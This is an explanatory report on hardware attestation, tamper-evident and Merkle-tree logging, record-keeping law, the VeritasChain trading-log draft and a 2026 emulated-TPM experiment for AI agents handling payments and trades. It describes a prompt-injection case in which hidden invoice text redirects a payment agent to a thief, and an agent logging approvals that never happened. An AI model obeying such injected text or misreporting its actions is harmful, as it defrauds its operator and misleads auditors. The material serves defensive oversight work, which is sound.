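# Hardware attestation and audit logging for AI systems with access to financial systems

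## How attestation and tamper-evident logging work

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere what software it is running. A chip in the machine holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the firmware, operating system and programs that the machine loaded. Tamper-evident logging keeps records in a way that lets anyone who checks them detect later changes. Both methods are older than today's AI systems, and engineers have used them for tasks such as checking routers and monitoring website certificates. They matter for AI because companies now let AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) pay bills, place trades and handle bank data. The organisation that runs an agent, its operator, usually also controls the machine and the records, so an outsider who wants to know what happened must either take the operator's word or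 find evidence that the operator could not have made up.

Consider a company whose AI agent handles supplier bills. An invoice for £48,000 arrives by email. The agent reads it, matches it to a purchase order and instructs the company's bank to pay. Three weeks later the supplier complains that no money has come. An investigator would want to know:

- which software and which model ran on the machine that sent the instruction;
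- who authorised the payment, and on what terms;
- what exactly the agent sent to the bank;
- whether the record of all this is complete.

Attestation only provides evidence about the state of the machine, such as which software it is running. Logs and signatures have to supply the other evidence, including whether anyone approved a payment. Both kinds are needed because an intact machine can send a payment that nobody approved, and someone may have swapped the model on a machine that sends an approved one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) treats authorisation and machine state separately because a signature on a record shows that the agent's software held a certain key, but not what that software was.

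### Who checks what

Most writing on attestation borrows its vocabulary from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet, issued it as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard, and it prescribes no message format. *RATS Architecture* divides the work among three main roles. The attester, here the company's server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues a signed verdict. The relying party, which is the bank in the invoice case, acts on the verdict. In the document's first example, which is close to this one, a bank's system refuses to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

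The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the signing key is inside a genuine device. A reference value provider, often the software's publisher, supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. For an AI agent, these parties could easily include a chip maker, an operating-system vendor and whoever built the agent and its model. One organisation may also hold several roles, which deserves some suspicion. If the company both runs the verifier and picks the reference values, the bank has little more than the company's word to rely on.

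The bank can get a verifier's result in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to the bank, as a traveller shows a government-issued passport. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts and waits for the result. The passport model lets the server reuse one result with several banks, but the result may be hours old when the payment goes out. The background-check model can give the bank a newer result, but payments then depend on reaching the verifier in time, and details of the company's software pass through the bank.

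Neither route stops a bad payment unless somebody acts on the result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the hardware specifications in this field, states that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files its results where nobody looks. Attestation supplies the proof, but any enforcement comes from the bank's refusal or from another party withholding a key, data or access.

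### From power-on to a signed quote

The evidence consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software or configuration that the machine takes before the software runs. A hash function, written H below, turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. If one character of the input changes, the new output looks unrelated to the original one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, but there is a published way to do so for SHA-1, an older function. An attacker who can produce two programs with the same hash can pass one off as the other.

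*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, December 2024) describes the whole procedure for routers and similar equipment, and the same steps apply to a server. In this process, called measured boot, each stage measures the next before handing over control. When the power comes on, a small piece of trusted code measures the firmware and then starts it. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, the loader measures the operating system's core, and the core can then measure applications such as the agent.

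The results go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements and signs statements about them. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four registers for this purpose, each big enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into a register. It can only "extend" the register, which the TPM does by this rule:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

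The sign || joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at r and the machine loads firmware, an operating system and the agent, with measurements a, b and c, the register ends up holding H(H(H(r || a) || b) || c). The same measurements in another order would give a different value.

Suppose an attacker has altered the agent's program file to redirect payments. The operating system measures the file before starting it, so the altered file's measurement is already in the register when the attacker's code runs. That code can extend the register but cannot remove anything from it. To restore the expected value, the attacker would have to find an extra measurement that hashes to it, which would take about 2^256 guesses with SHA-256. A reset clears the register but also restarts the machine from the trusted code.

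One 32-byte value cannot tell a verifier which programs ran, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. Nobody needs to sign this log, because the register exposes any change to it. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the server with a request for evidence.
2. The TPM reads its registers, puts their values together with the nonce and signs the package with an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The signed package is a quote.
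3. The server returns the quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It runs the event log through the extend rule to see whether the result equals the signed registers, and then compares the entries that matter with the reference values.

Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the device if any of these checks fails.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a company could save a quote from a day when its server was clean and keep presenting it. The nonce shows only that the TPM signed the quote recently, and the measurements inside may be much older. A server that booted in March can answer a June nonce with a fresh quote about what it loaded in March. Linux can narrow this gap by measuring each program as it starts, but that doesn't detect an attacker who changes a program already in memory. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of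 running software out of their procedure as a much larger problem. The machine can also change just after it signs the quote. Birkholz and colleagues accept that there will always be some interval in which this can happen, so the bank has to decide how old a result it will accept for a £48,000 payment.

A dishonest operator could also use a clean machine to answer the verifier and a modified one to connect to the bank. Fedorkow and colleagues counter this by giving each device two keys, one to prove its identity and one to sign quotes, with certificates that carry the same serial number. The verifier can then tell whether the quote comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Showing that a particular payment came from that machine also requires linking the payment record to the quote, as Sokolov did in a small experiment on an emulated chip.

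Keeping the reference values up to date may be the most laborious part of running such a system. Firmware starts in a fixed order, so its vendor can publish a single expected register value. An operating system loads programs in varying order, so the verifier may have to check each item in the event log, which can cover thousands of files. An AI agent adds its own program, settings, standing instructions and model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Each needs a reference value, and each update needs a new one. If the operator has not set up the machine to measure the weights, the quote will identify the operating system but not the model. If the agent calls a model hosted by another company, a quote from the agent's server can at best identify the program that makes the call, and the model's host would have to attest its own machines.

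Attestation starts from a root of trust, the component on which every later check depends. Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement, so the verifier has to trust whoever made and installed it. The verifier also has to trust the factory that put the key in the chip. Physical custody matters too, because if someone steals a TPM from a genuine machine and fits it into a counterfeit, the verifier may be unable to tell the two machines apart.

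### What a TPM, a TEE and an HSM each protect

A TPM protects the record of what the machine loaded and the keys that sign quotes about that record. The current version of the specification, Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, dates from March 2026. A TPM does not protect the agent's memory while it works, so an administrator with full control of the server could read the invoice, the agent's passwords and the outgoing payment without changing the TPM's registers.

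A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates a running program and its data from everything else on the machine. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it, so the protection holds even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs this way. A TEE can also produce quotes about the code inside it, so the bank doesn't need to trust the rest of the software on the server. A malicious host can still sometimes infer what happens inside the TEE from timing and similar leaks. Large models also do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors, which need their own protection and attestation.

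A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that protects keys by signing on request without ever revealing the key. If the company keeps its payment key in an HSM, a thief who copies the server's entire disk still cannot sign payments from elsewhere. However, the HSM will ordinarily sign whatever a caller with the right credentials submits, and the agent has those credentials. Unless someone has set limits on payees or amounts, a compromised agent can get payments signed as easily as an uncompromised one. The device categories overlap somewhat. IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) classes the TPM as a kind of HSM. A company could reasonably use all three devices for the invoice agent, with a TPM to attest to the server's start-up, a TEE to isolate the agent and an HSM to hold the payment key.

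### Hash chains and anchoring

What the agent did after it started is a matter for the log. The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1) || entry i)

A hash-chained log applies the TPM's extend rule to events instead of software. Suppose entry 700 records the £48,000 payment and someone later changes the payee's account number. That changes h(700), which changes h(701), and so on up to the newest hash. An auditor who holds a true copy of the newest hash can recompute the chain and will get a different hash.

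The auditor needs that copy to detect tampering by the operator. An operator who controls the whole log can alter entry 700, recompute every hash after it and present a chain with no visible flaw. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million entries in seconds. Anchoring makes such changes detectable by requiring the operator to regularly publish the log's current hash or deposit it with an outside party, such as an auditor or the bank. Any change to entries up to that point would then contradict the recorded hash. Later entries stay exposed until the next anchor. An operator who anchors only at midnight has the rest of the day to alter the record of a 9 a.m. payment or cut it off the end of the chain. The interval between anchors therefore deserves as much attention as the choice of hash function.

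Another practical drawback of chains is that, to show that the £48,000 entry belongs to a chain with a given final hash, the company must give the auditor every entry that follows it. If the payment is halfway through a log of 1,048,576 entries, that is 524,288 entries, or about 262 megabytes at 500 bytes each. This also reveals half a million payments unrelated to the dispute.

### Merkle trees

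A Merkle tree removes both problems. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one precisely in an experimental specification from December 2021 for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and continues until a single hash remains. That last hash is the root, and it depends on every entry. In symbols:

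leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish log entries from pairs of hashes inside the tree. Without them, an attacker could present such a pair as an entry.

If a log has seven entries and the payment is the fourth, the company gives the auditor the payment entry and three hashes: one for entry 3, one for entries 1 and 2, and one for entries 5 to 7. The auditor hashes the payment and combines the result with the hash for entry 3 to get the hash for entries 3 and 4. Combining that with the hash for entries 1 and 2 gives the hash for the first four entries, and combining that with the hash for entries 5 to 7 gives the root. If this root matches the one the company anchored earlier, the auditor has confirmed that the payment is in the log without seeing any other entry.

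Each step up the tree roughly doubles the number of entries that a hash covers, so the proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. In a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, an auditor needs 20 hashes to get from one entry to the root. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, that is 640 bytes, plus the entry itself. Doubling the log adds one more hash.

The tree also supports a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains last month's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. According to Laurie and colleagues, the proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for the million-entry log. An auditor who kept last month's root can use the proof to confirm that the company has not changed any of last month's entries, without downloading either log.

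A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, showing the bank a tree that contains the payment and the tax authority one that omits it. Each tree is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks cannot detect this and conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party. The deception fails if the bank and the tax authority compare roots, or if both insist on a root from the same public place.

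### Limits of a valid quote and an intact log

Anyone who controls the disk can alter or delete a tamper-evident record, so the protection depends on someone checking the record and noticing. This is weaker than a tamper-proof record, which nobody could alter. Laurie and colleagues say their certificate logs let interested parties detect a wrongly issued certificate but do not prevent its issue. For a payment, detection may come after the money has gone. The term "tamper-proof" still appears in marketing. RAND's page, for instance, repeats one vendor's description of TEEs as "tamper-proof against physical access", though researchers with physical access to servers have forged attestation quotes.

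An intact log can also contain false entries. If the agent writes "approved by the finance manager" when no manager approved anything, the chain will preserve that entry. A signature made with a key that only the manager holds, over a message that names the payee's account and the amount, would be better evidence of approval because the agent's software cannot produce it by itself. Timestamps can also be wrong. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock, so the time in a log entry may come from a clock that the operator can set.

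Completeness is even harder to verify, because hashing can't detect an event that was never logged, and numbering the entries only helps detect deletions. Missing payments are easier to find because the bank keeps its own record, which an investigator can compare with the agent's log line by line. There is no such second record of the invoices that the agent read and ignored, or of a warning that it saw before paying.

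Attestation does not show whether the software behaves well. Suppose the £48,000 invoice contained white text on a white background, telling the agent that the supplier had changed banks, and the agent obeyed and paid a thief. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Every measurement still matches its reference value, since nobody altered a program or the weights. The HSM signs, and the log correctly records the thief's account number. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain that a TEE confirms that the running code is the code someone loaded, but runs a hijacked agent just as it would a sound one. They add that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so knowing which model ran is not enough to predict what it would do next. The evidence is still of some use to the investigator, who can set aside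 the possibility of swapped software and look for the email.

Even without an attacker, a matching hash shows only that the software is the expected version. The Trusted Computing Group therefore treats a software hash as meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit of the code. An auditor can read a payment program's source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. The nearest substitute is a set of test results for that exact weights file, and no test set will contain every invoice that a supplier, or someone posing as one, might send.

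## Logging AI trading decisions: the VeritasChain draft and the record-keeping rules

In February 2016 thieves broke into the payment system of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and ordered transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They tried to take $951 million, and about $81 million was still missing in April. That month Sergei Shevchenko of the security company BAE Systems published "Two Bytes to $951m", an analysis of malware linked to the theft. The malware changed two bytes in the bank's software for Swift, the network over which banks send each other payment instructions, so that an internal check always passed. It could then delete records of transfers from the bank's database, and it sent altered copies of confirmation messages to the printer.

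The bank's records failed because software on the same machine could rewrite them. Its authorisation controls also failed. The New York Fed received instructions that Swift had authenticated in the normal way, although nobody entitled to approve them had done so. A tamper-evident log with an outside anchor could have exposed the deletions, but it would have recorded the transfers as valid messages without stopping them. Both problems arise when an AI agent trades, because its operator may want to change the record after a loss and the agent may send a correctly signed order that nobody wanted.

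### What the law requires of trading records

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. The rule applies equally whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. Firms that kept these records electronically previously had to use write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. The SEC (2022) added an alternative, an ordinary database with a full audit trail, and set May 3, 2023 as the compliance date.

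Brokers had complained that they were running a second storage system for no purpose except to satisfy the rule. The SEC conceded that its own staff usually took data from the firms' everyday systems, and asked for the write-once copy only if they suspected alteration. Under the current text in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, the audit trail must include:

- every modification and deletion;
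- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record;
- the identity of the individual who did it, "if applicable";
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

The SEC required identities only "if applicable" after a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. Firms must log the time of automated actions, but identities only for individuals. If an AI agent amends a record, the firm must therefore log the time, but the rule does not expressly require it to record which agent or model made the change. An examiner might still ask for that information under the catch-all at the end of the list.

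The audit trail also covers only final records that another rule already requires. For example, the SEC says a firm needs an audit trail for its finished blotter, the daily list of its trades, but not for each update during the day. An AI system's reasons for placing an order could easily fall outside the rule.

Neither option requires a hash chain, a digital signature or an anchor with an outside party. Write-once storage doesn't require special hardware either; the SEC has accepted purely software-based versions since 2019. According to FINRA (2022), the brokers' self-regulatory body, firms no longer have to assure their examining authority in advance that the system meets the conditions. But they must name a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party who promises to hand over records if the firm fails to. This requirement gives regulators access to the audit trail, but no independent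 way to tell whether the firm has doctored it.

In a 2017 petition, trade associations asked for a looser rule, a general duty to have appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted a testable outcome, namely whether the firm can produce a changed or deleted record in its original form. The rule may change again, since Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists broker-dealer record-keeping among the subjects of possible new rules.

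European law pays more attention to time. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms that use high-frequency algorithms to keep accurate, time-ordered records of their orders, including cancelled ones. Its clock standard, known as RTS 25, originally set these limits on how far a trading firm's clock could drift from Coordinated Universal Time:

- 100 microseconds for high-frequency algorithmic trading;
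- 1 millisecond for most other electronic trading;
- 1 second for trading by voice.

Investigators need this precision to put events from several firms and exchanges in order. If one firm's clock is 5 milliseconds slow, an order it sent in response to a price change can appear to come before the change. But an accurate clock doesn't prevent the firm from changing the recorded time afterwards.

The EU AI Act also requires logging, but its rules cover less of finance than one might expect. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. None of these articles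 requires the logs to be tamper-evident.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In finance, it covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not list trading. A bank whose AI system screens loan applicants will therefore have to keep logs under Article 12, but a fund will not have to do so merely because its AI agent buys shares. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

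### Signed statements and receipts

A trading firm can therefore comply with all of these rules while outsiders still have to take its word. *A SCITT Profile for Verifiable Audit Trails in Algorithmic Trading* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes the VeritasChain Protocol, which would let outsiders check the log. Version 03 of the draft is dated July 21, 2026.

The protocol applies a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out this design, mainly for software. For example, a software company might use SCITT to publish a signed list of a program's components, so that the company cannot later deny having issued the list.

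In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which maintains an append-only log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of published conditions for entry. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, its signature over a proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service. The service must also put its policies in the log so an auditor can repeat its checks.

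Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation, and it has similar limits. Registration proves who issued a statement, not that the statement is true. Issuers can also register some statements and hold back others. The SCITT architecture therefore advises people who rely on statements to reject any that lack a receipt from a service they trust. That works well for software, because a customer can refuse to install a program that lacks a receipt. It is less useful to a regulator, who may not know that a missing trading record ever existed.

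### Following one order

Kamimura gives a complete sample event, in which an algorithm offers to buy 100 Apple shares at up to $185.50 each. The event has three parts:

- **Header:** an event ID, the time in two formats, the event type (ORD, for order), the name of the actor (algo-momentum-001), the sequence number 42 and the policy under which the service should register it.
- **Payload:** the terms of the order, the algorithm's version (momentum-v2.3), its reasons (a technical indicator showing that the share has fallen sharply, and a jump in trading volume), a confidence score of 0.87 and a note that the order passed a risk check.
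- **Security:** a hash of the header and payload, the name of the signature algorithm and, optionally, the hash of the same actor's previous event.

Suppose the surrounding events are also in the log. The order would then pass through the protocol as follows:

1. The algorithm spots a buying opportunity, and the trading system records a signal event (SIG), number 41.
2. The system creates order event 42. It arranges the text in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same hash, and signs the event.
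3. The system sends the signed event to the transparency service. The service checks the format, the policy name, the signature, the time, the sequence number and, if there is one, the link to the previous event.
4. The service adds the event to its log and returns a receipt.
5. The exchange acknowledges the order and later fills it. The trading system records an acknowledgement (ACK) as event 43 and an execution (EXE) as event 44, each with its own receipt.
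6. If the operator has chosen to use anchoring, somebody periodically publishes the log's Merkle root on a public blockchain or deposits it with a timestamping authority.

The order never waits for a receipt. The service can refuse to register a badly formed event, but the order may already be at the exchange, so the protocol records trades without controlling them. An exchange could use the protocol to control trades by rejecting orders that arrive without a receipt. Kamimura does not propose this, and few fast traders would welcome the delay.

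The trading system also writes events 43 and 44, which are the firm's account of what the exchange replied. The exchange signs neither. Similarly, at Bangladesh Bank, genuine confirmations came from outside, but staff saw the versions that the compromised machine printed. A record signed by the receiving party would be better evidence.

Two of the service's checks could cause trouble in practice. Each sequence number must be exactly one higher than the last, so if event 43 gets lost on the way, the service has to reject event 44 until 43 arrives. An algorithm that sends thousands of orders a minute would need a queue and a way to resend missing events. The format check requires the service to read the payload, whereas SCITT generally lets an issuer submit only a hash of sensitive material. A firm that uses the VeritasChain Protocol would be showing the service its orders and its reasons for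 them, apart from any fields it encrypts, and trading firms guard that information closely.

### Timestamps and keys

The draft has three levels of conformance, with different requirements for clocks, anchoring and keys:

| | Silver | Gold | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy | About 10 milliseconds | About 1 millisecond | Under 1 microsecond |
| Anchoring, if used | Daily | Hourly | Every minute |
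| Storage of signing key | Software | Software or HSM | HSM |
| Link to previous event | Optional | Optional | Recommended |

Kamimura warns that Silver is unsuitable for trading systems subject to RTS 25 or Rule 17a-4, and intends it for development, testing and unregulated trading. The draft gives no such warning about Gold, but Gold's clock accuracy of about 1 millisecond would miss the 100-microsecond limit for high-frequency trading by a factor of ten, so a high-frequency firm would need Platinum. The mention of Rule 17a-4 is odd, because the rule's paragraph on electronic records requires dates and times but sets no standard for clock accuracy.

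The draft's sample event contains three conflicting times, which raises doubts about how carefully anyone has tested the format. The readable timestamp is 09:30 on March 15, 2026, the count of nanoseconds since 1970 in the same header works out to 10:30 on March 15, 2025, and the time in the event ID decodes to April 10, 2025. Kamimura relies on the time in the ID matching the nanosecond count to guard against backdating, so the example would fail that test. The error may be a simple slip in an illustration. However, the formal list of registration checks covers only the nanosecond count, so a service that followed the list exactly would not compare the three times.

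Only Platinum requires hardware protection of keys. At Silver or Gold, a firm can keep the signing key in a file on the trading server. An intruder who takes over the server could then copy the key and sign events from anywhere. An HSM would prevent copying, but an intruder who controlled the trading system, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves controlled the payment software, could still misuse the key.

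No level requires attestation of the trading system. The system reports its own version label, "momentum-v2.3", and the service has no measurement to check it against. If someone replaced the algorithm but kept the label, every signature and receipt would still be valid.

### Erasing a client's data by destroying a key

An append-only log is hard to reconcile with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data. Kamimura proposes crypto-shredding. The trading system encrypts fields such as the client and account numbers with a key stored outside the log, and computes the event's hash over the encrypted text. To erase the client's data, the firm destroys the key. Nobody can then read the encrypted fields, but the hashes, receipts and anchors remain valid.

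Version 03 adds an ERASURE event to record this. The event lists the affected events, the reason (a client request, the end of the retention period or a legal order), the person or office that authorised the erasure, and evidence that the key was destroyed, such as a statement from an HSM. Such a statement can show that one device destroyed its copy of the key, but not that no other copy exists.

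Crypto-shredding could also help a dishonest operator. Kamimura suggests that firms consider encrypting the whole payload of highly sensitive events. A firm could then destroy the key to an embarrassing order, and a regulator could prove that an event had existed but not read what it contained. The ERASURE event would record the deletion and who authorised it, but the firm would not need outside approval first. Birkholz and colleagues designed SCITT partly so that issuers could not "hide or shred the evidence" when it became inconvenient.

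The technique can also put a US broker in breach of Rule 17a-4, since a firm using the audit-trail option must be able to re-create the original record. Kamimura acknowledges the difficulty, leaves the legal question to each jurisdiction, and includes an optional field for naming the law that requires the firm to keep the data. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a firm has a legal duty to keep, so in most cases the firm should keep the key until the retention period ends. A regulator that wanted certainty could hold a copy of the keys until then.

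### Which kinds of tampering the protocol detects

An operator who wants to mislead an investigator has several options, and the protocol deals with some of them much better than others.

| What the operator does | Does the protocol expose it? | Whose help does the investigator need? |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a registered event | Yes | Someone outside the firm who holds an earlier receipt, root or anchor |
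| Deletes a registered event | Yes | The same |
| Never logs an order | No | The exchange or clearing house, which has its own record |
| Backdates an event | Partly | An independent transparency service, or an outside anchor |
| Logs a false reason or approval | No | Someone with separate evidence of what happened |

Protection against alteration and deletion depends heavily on who runs the transparency service. Kamimura does not require the service to be independent of the trading firm. A firm that ran its own service and did not anchor the log could rebuild it and issue new receipts.

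The optional hash chain would hinder such a firm less than an ordinary hash chain would. As the draft defines the fields, an event's hash covers its header and payload but not the previous event's hash, which sits in the security part. Changing one event therefore does not change every later hash. A firm that rewrote event 42 would have to correct the link in event 43 and sign both events again, but the hash of event 43 would stay the same, so the link in event 44 would still match. The Merkle tree does cover the whole log, so detecting the rewrite would depend almost entirely on the tree and its anchors.

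Kamimura's claims about omission are harder to accept. The draft presents anchoring as the main way to verify completeness because a firm without it could withhold events before publishing a root, but a firm that uses anchoring can do the same. Sequence numbers don't reveal omissions either, because a firm can give an omitted order's number to the next event. Regular "heartbeat" events would show that a system had stopped logging for an hour, but not that it had skipped one trade. Elsewhere, Kamimura concedes that these measures do not guarantee completeness.

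The exchange's records would show if a trade were missing from the firm's log, and a bank's records would show a missing payment, but neither would show a missing signal. A firm could leave out a warning that its algorithm received a minute before buying, and no outside record would reveal the omission.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar log for AI agents in general but is more cautious on this point. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees the integrity only of events that reach the recorder. Once an attacker controls the machine, it says, the system cannot guarantee the integrity of new entries, only of the history before the break-in. The same limit applies to the VeritasChain Protocol, where the trading system also describes its own actions.

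Backdating can be detected only in some cases. Suppose a firm's algorithm buys a share at 9:05, the price jumps, and at 9:50 the firm adds a signal stamped 9:04 to make a lucky purchase look like a reasoned one. An independent service should reject the event if 46 minutes counts as "too old", but Kamimura leaves that limit to the service. An hourly anchor at 10:00 proves only that the signal existed by 10:00, which is true whether or not the firm backdated it. An anchor every minute would expose the deception, because the signal would be missing from the 9:05 root. The sequence number might also reveal the backdating, since the late signal would have a higher number than the purchase it supposedly prompted. The registration checks do not require times to rise with the sequence numbers, so an investigator would have to look for this.

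Frequent anchoring can be inexpensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their own system mainly on artificial workloads and put the cost of anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 at $2.30. That is about a quarter of a cent per anchor, so anchoring every minute would cost a little over $3 a day at the same price. The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (showing different histories to different people) that they tried, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible for an agent paying invoices, but a high-frequency trader would probably want to keep that delay out of the path of its orders.

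Their comparison of anchoring methods suggests that a trading firm may not need a blockchain. They find a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral body to hold the evidence. A regulated firm already has a regulator that could receive a 32-byte hash every minute.

### The draft's standing and use

Kamimura alone wrote the VeritasChain draft, and version 03 expires on January 22, 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each one carries a notice that readers should cite it only as work in progress. SCITT is much further along. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed in August 2026 that the architecture had become a proposed standard in June and that the interface for talking to transparency services was in the final editing queue. The VeritasChain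 Protocol builds on both, but the IETF's approval of them doesn't extend to it.

Members of the SCITT working group commented on an early version. In version 02, from January 2026, Kamimura made the link to the previous event optional instead of compulsory, and clarified that certification requires anchoring but the protocol itself does not. A firm can therefore claim to follow the protocol without an outside anchor. Anchoring must happen at least daily for Silver certification and every minute for Platinum. The certifying body would be the VeritasChain Standards Organization, to which Kamimura belongs.

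Kamimura names no exchange, broker or regulator that uses the protocol, and reports no trial with live orders. The rules give firms little reason to adopt it early. A US broker can satisfy Rule 17a-4 with an ordinary audit trail, and the AI Act's logging duties, which the draft cites among its regulatory considerations, do not cover trading as such. Early users are more likely to be firms that need to prove their records to a particular party, such as a fund whose investors want proof that it did not rewrite its trading history. The protocol would give those investors good evidence that the history had not changed since the last anchor, but they would still have to trust the fund's account of which model had made the decisions.

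## Tying an agent's record to the machine that ran it: a 2026 experiment

An agent that pays invoices would normally report its own model's name, as a trading system does in a VeritasChain log. Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, asks what happens when that report is wrong. If a company has told its regulator that it runs a particular audited model, and someone then swaps in a cheaper model or switches off a safety filter, the altered software can still use the signing key. Its action records carry valid signatures and still name the audited model, because the software being checked writes those records itself.

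Sokolov compares such records to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself. Investigators have more reason to trust a flight recorder, because the manufacturer seals it and someone independent of the crew opens it. A TPM has some of the same advantages, since the operator did not build it and cannot set its registers at will, but its evidence is difficult to connect to a particular payment.

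### Putting the outcome inside the quote

Software that asks a TPM for a quote can supply a short piece of data of its own, which the TPM signs along with the registers. The verifier's nonce normally goes there. Sokolov adds the hash of the action's outcome, so that a single signature covers the state of the machine, the outcome and the nonce:

quote = Sign(register values, H(outcome), nonce)

Suppose the outcome in the invoice case is "£48,000 paid to the account ending 4471". If the company later changes the account number in its record, the hash of the new text will not match the hash in the quote. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, already has a field for including such a hash in a quote, and a system called Keylime already checks TPM quotes from servers continuously. Sokolov claims as new only the combination of an action record and evidence about the machine, tied together and judged together.

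The scheme depends on an outsider issuing a nonce at the time of the payment, which an investigator who arrives later cannot do. The bank is a natural choice because it already sees every payment. It should also keep the quote, since otherwise the company could have its own TPM sign a second one with the old nonce and a changed outcome.

A TPM signs whatever hash the caller supplies and cannot check what the hash stands for. The quote therefore shows only that something on a machine in that measured state requested a signature over that outcome, not that the model produced it. An intruder's program could request a quote for an invented payment, and the registers would reveal the program only if the operating system had measured it before it ran.

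The quote also comes too late to prevent an action, because an outcome exists only once the agent has acted. To use the scheme for enforcement, a bank could ask for a quote over the payment instruction and refuse to pay if the check failed, though Sokolov did not test this.

### Four cases on an emulated chip

Sokolov ran the experiment on one workstation, using a program called swtpm that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up extended registers 0 to 3 with measurements, and register 3 held a stand-in for the model's measurement. Sokolov then made up an action record, bound its outcome to a quote and wrote a small verifier to check the signature, the nonce and outcome, and the registers. There were four cases:

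| What Sokolov did | Result |
|---|---|
| Presented a quote from a good machine with a fresh nonce | Attested: every check passed |
| Put a different hash into register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested: the signature was valid, but the registers did not match the reference values |
| Replayed the good quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired: the freshness check failed |
| Presented a forged outcome with the good quote | Rejected: the outcome did not match the signed data |

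One would expect these results from the design of a TPM. The experiment shows that existing tools can produce the intended verdicts, but it provides little evidence of how well the scheme would resist an attack. The scheme is supposed to guard against an operator who controls the machine, but an emulated TPM keeps its keys in ordinary software, where that operator could copy them and sign any register values.

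Sokolov acknowledges this and other limits. The experiment did not hash a real model file, and the action record was synthetic. The verifier did not check whether the signing key belonged to a genuine TPM. The "expired" case covered a replayed quote but not a lapsed certificate. Every test assumed that the action was properly authorised, so the experiment varied only the evidence about the machine.

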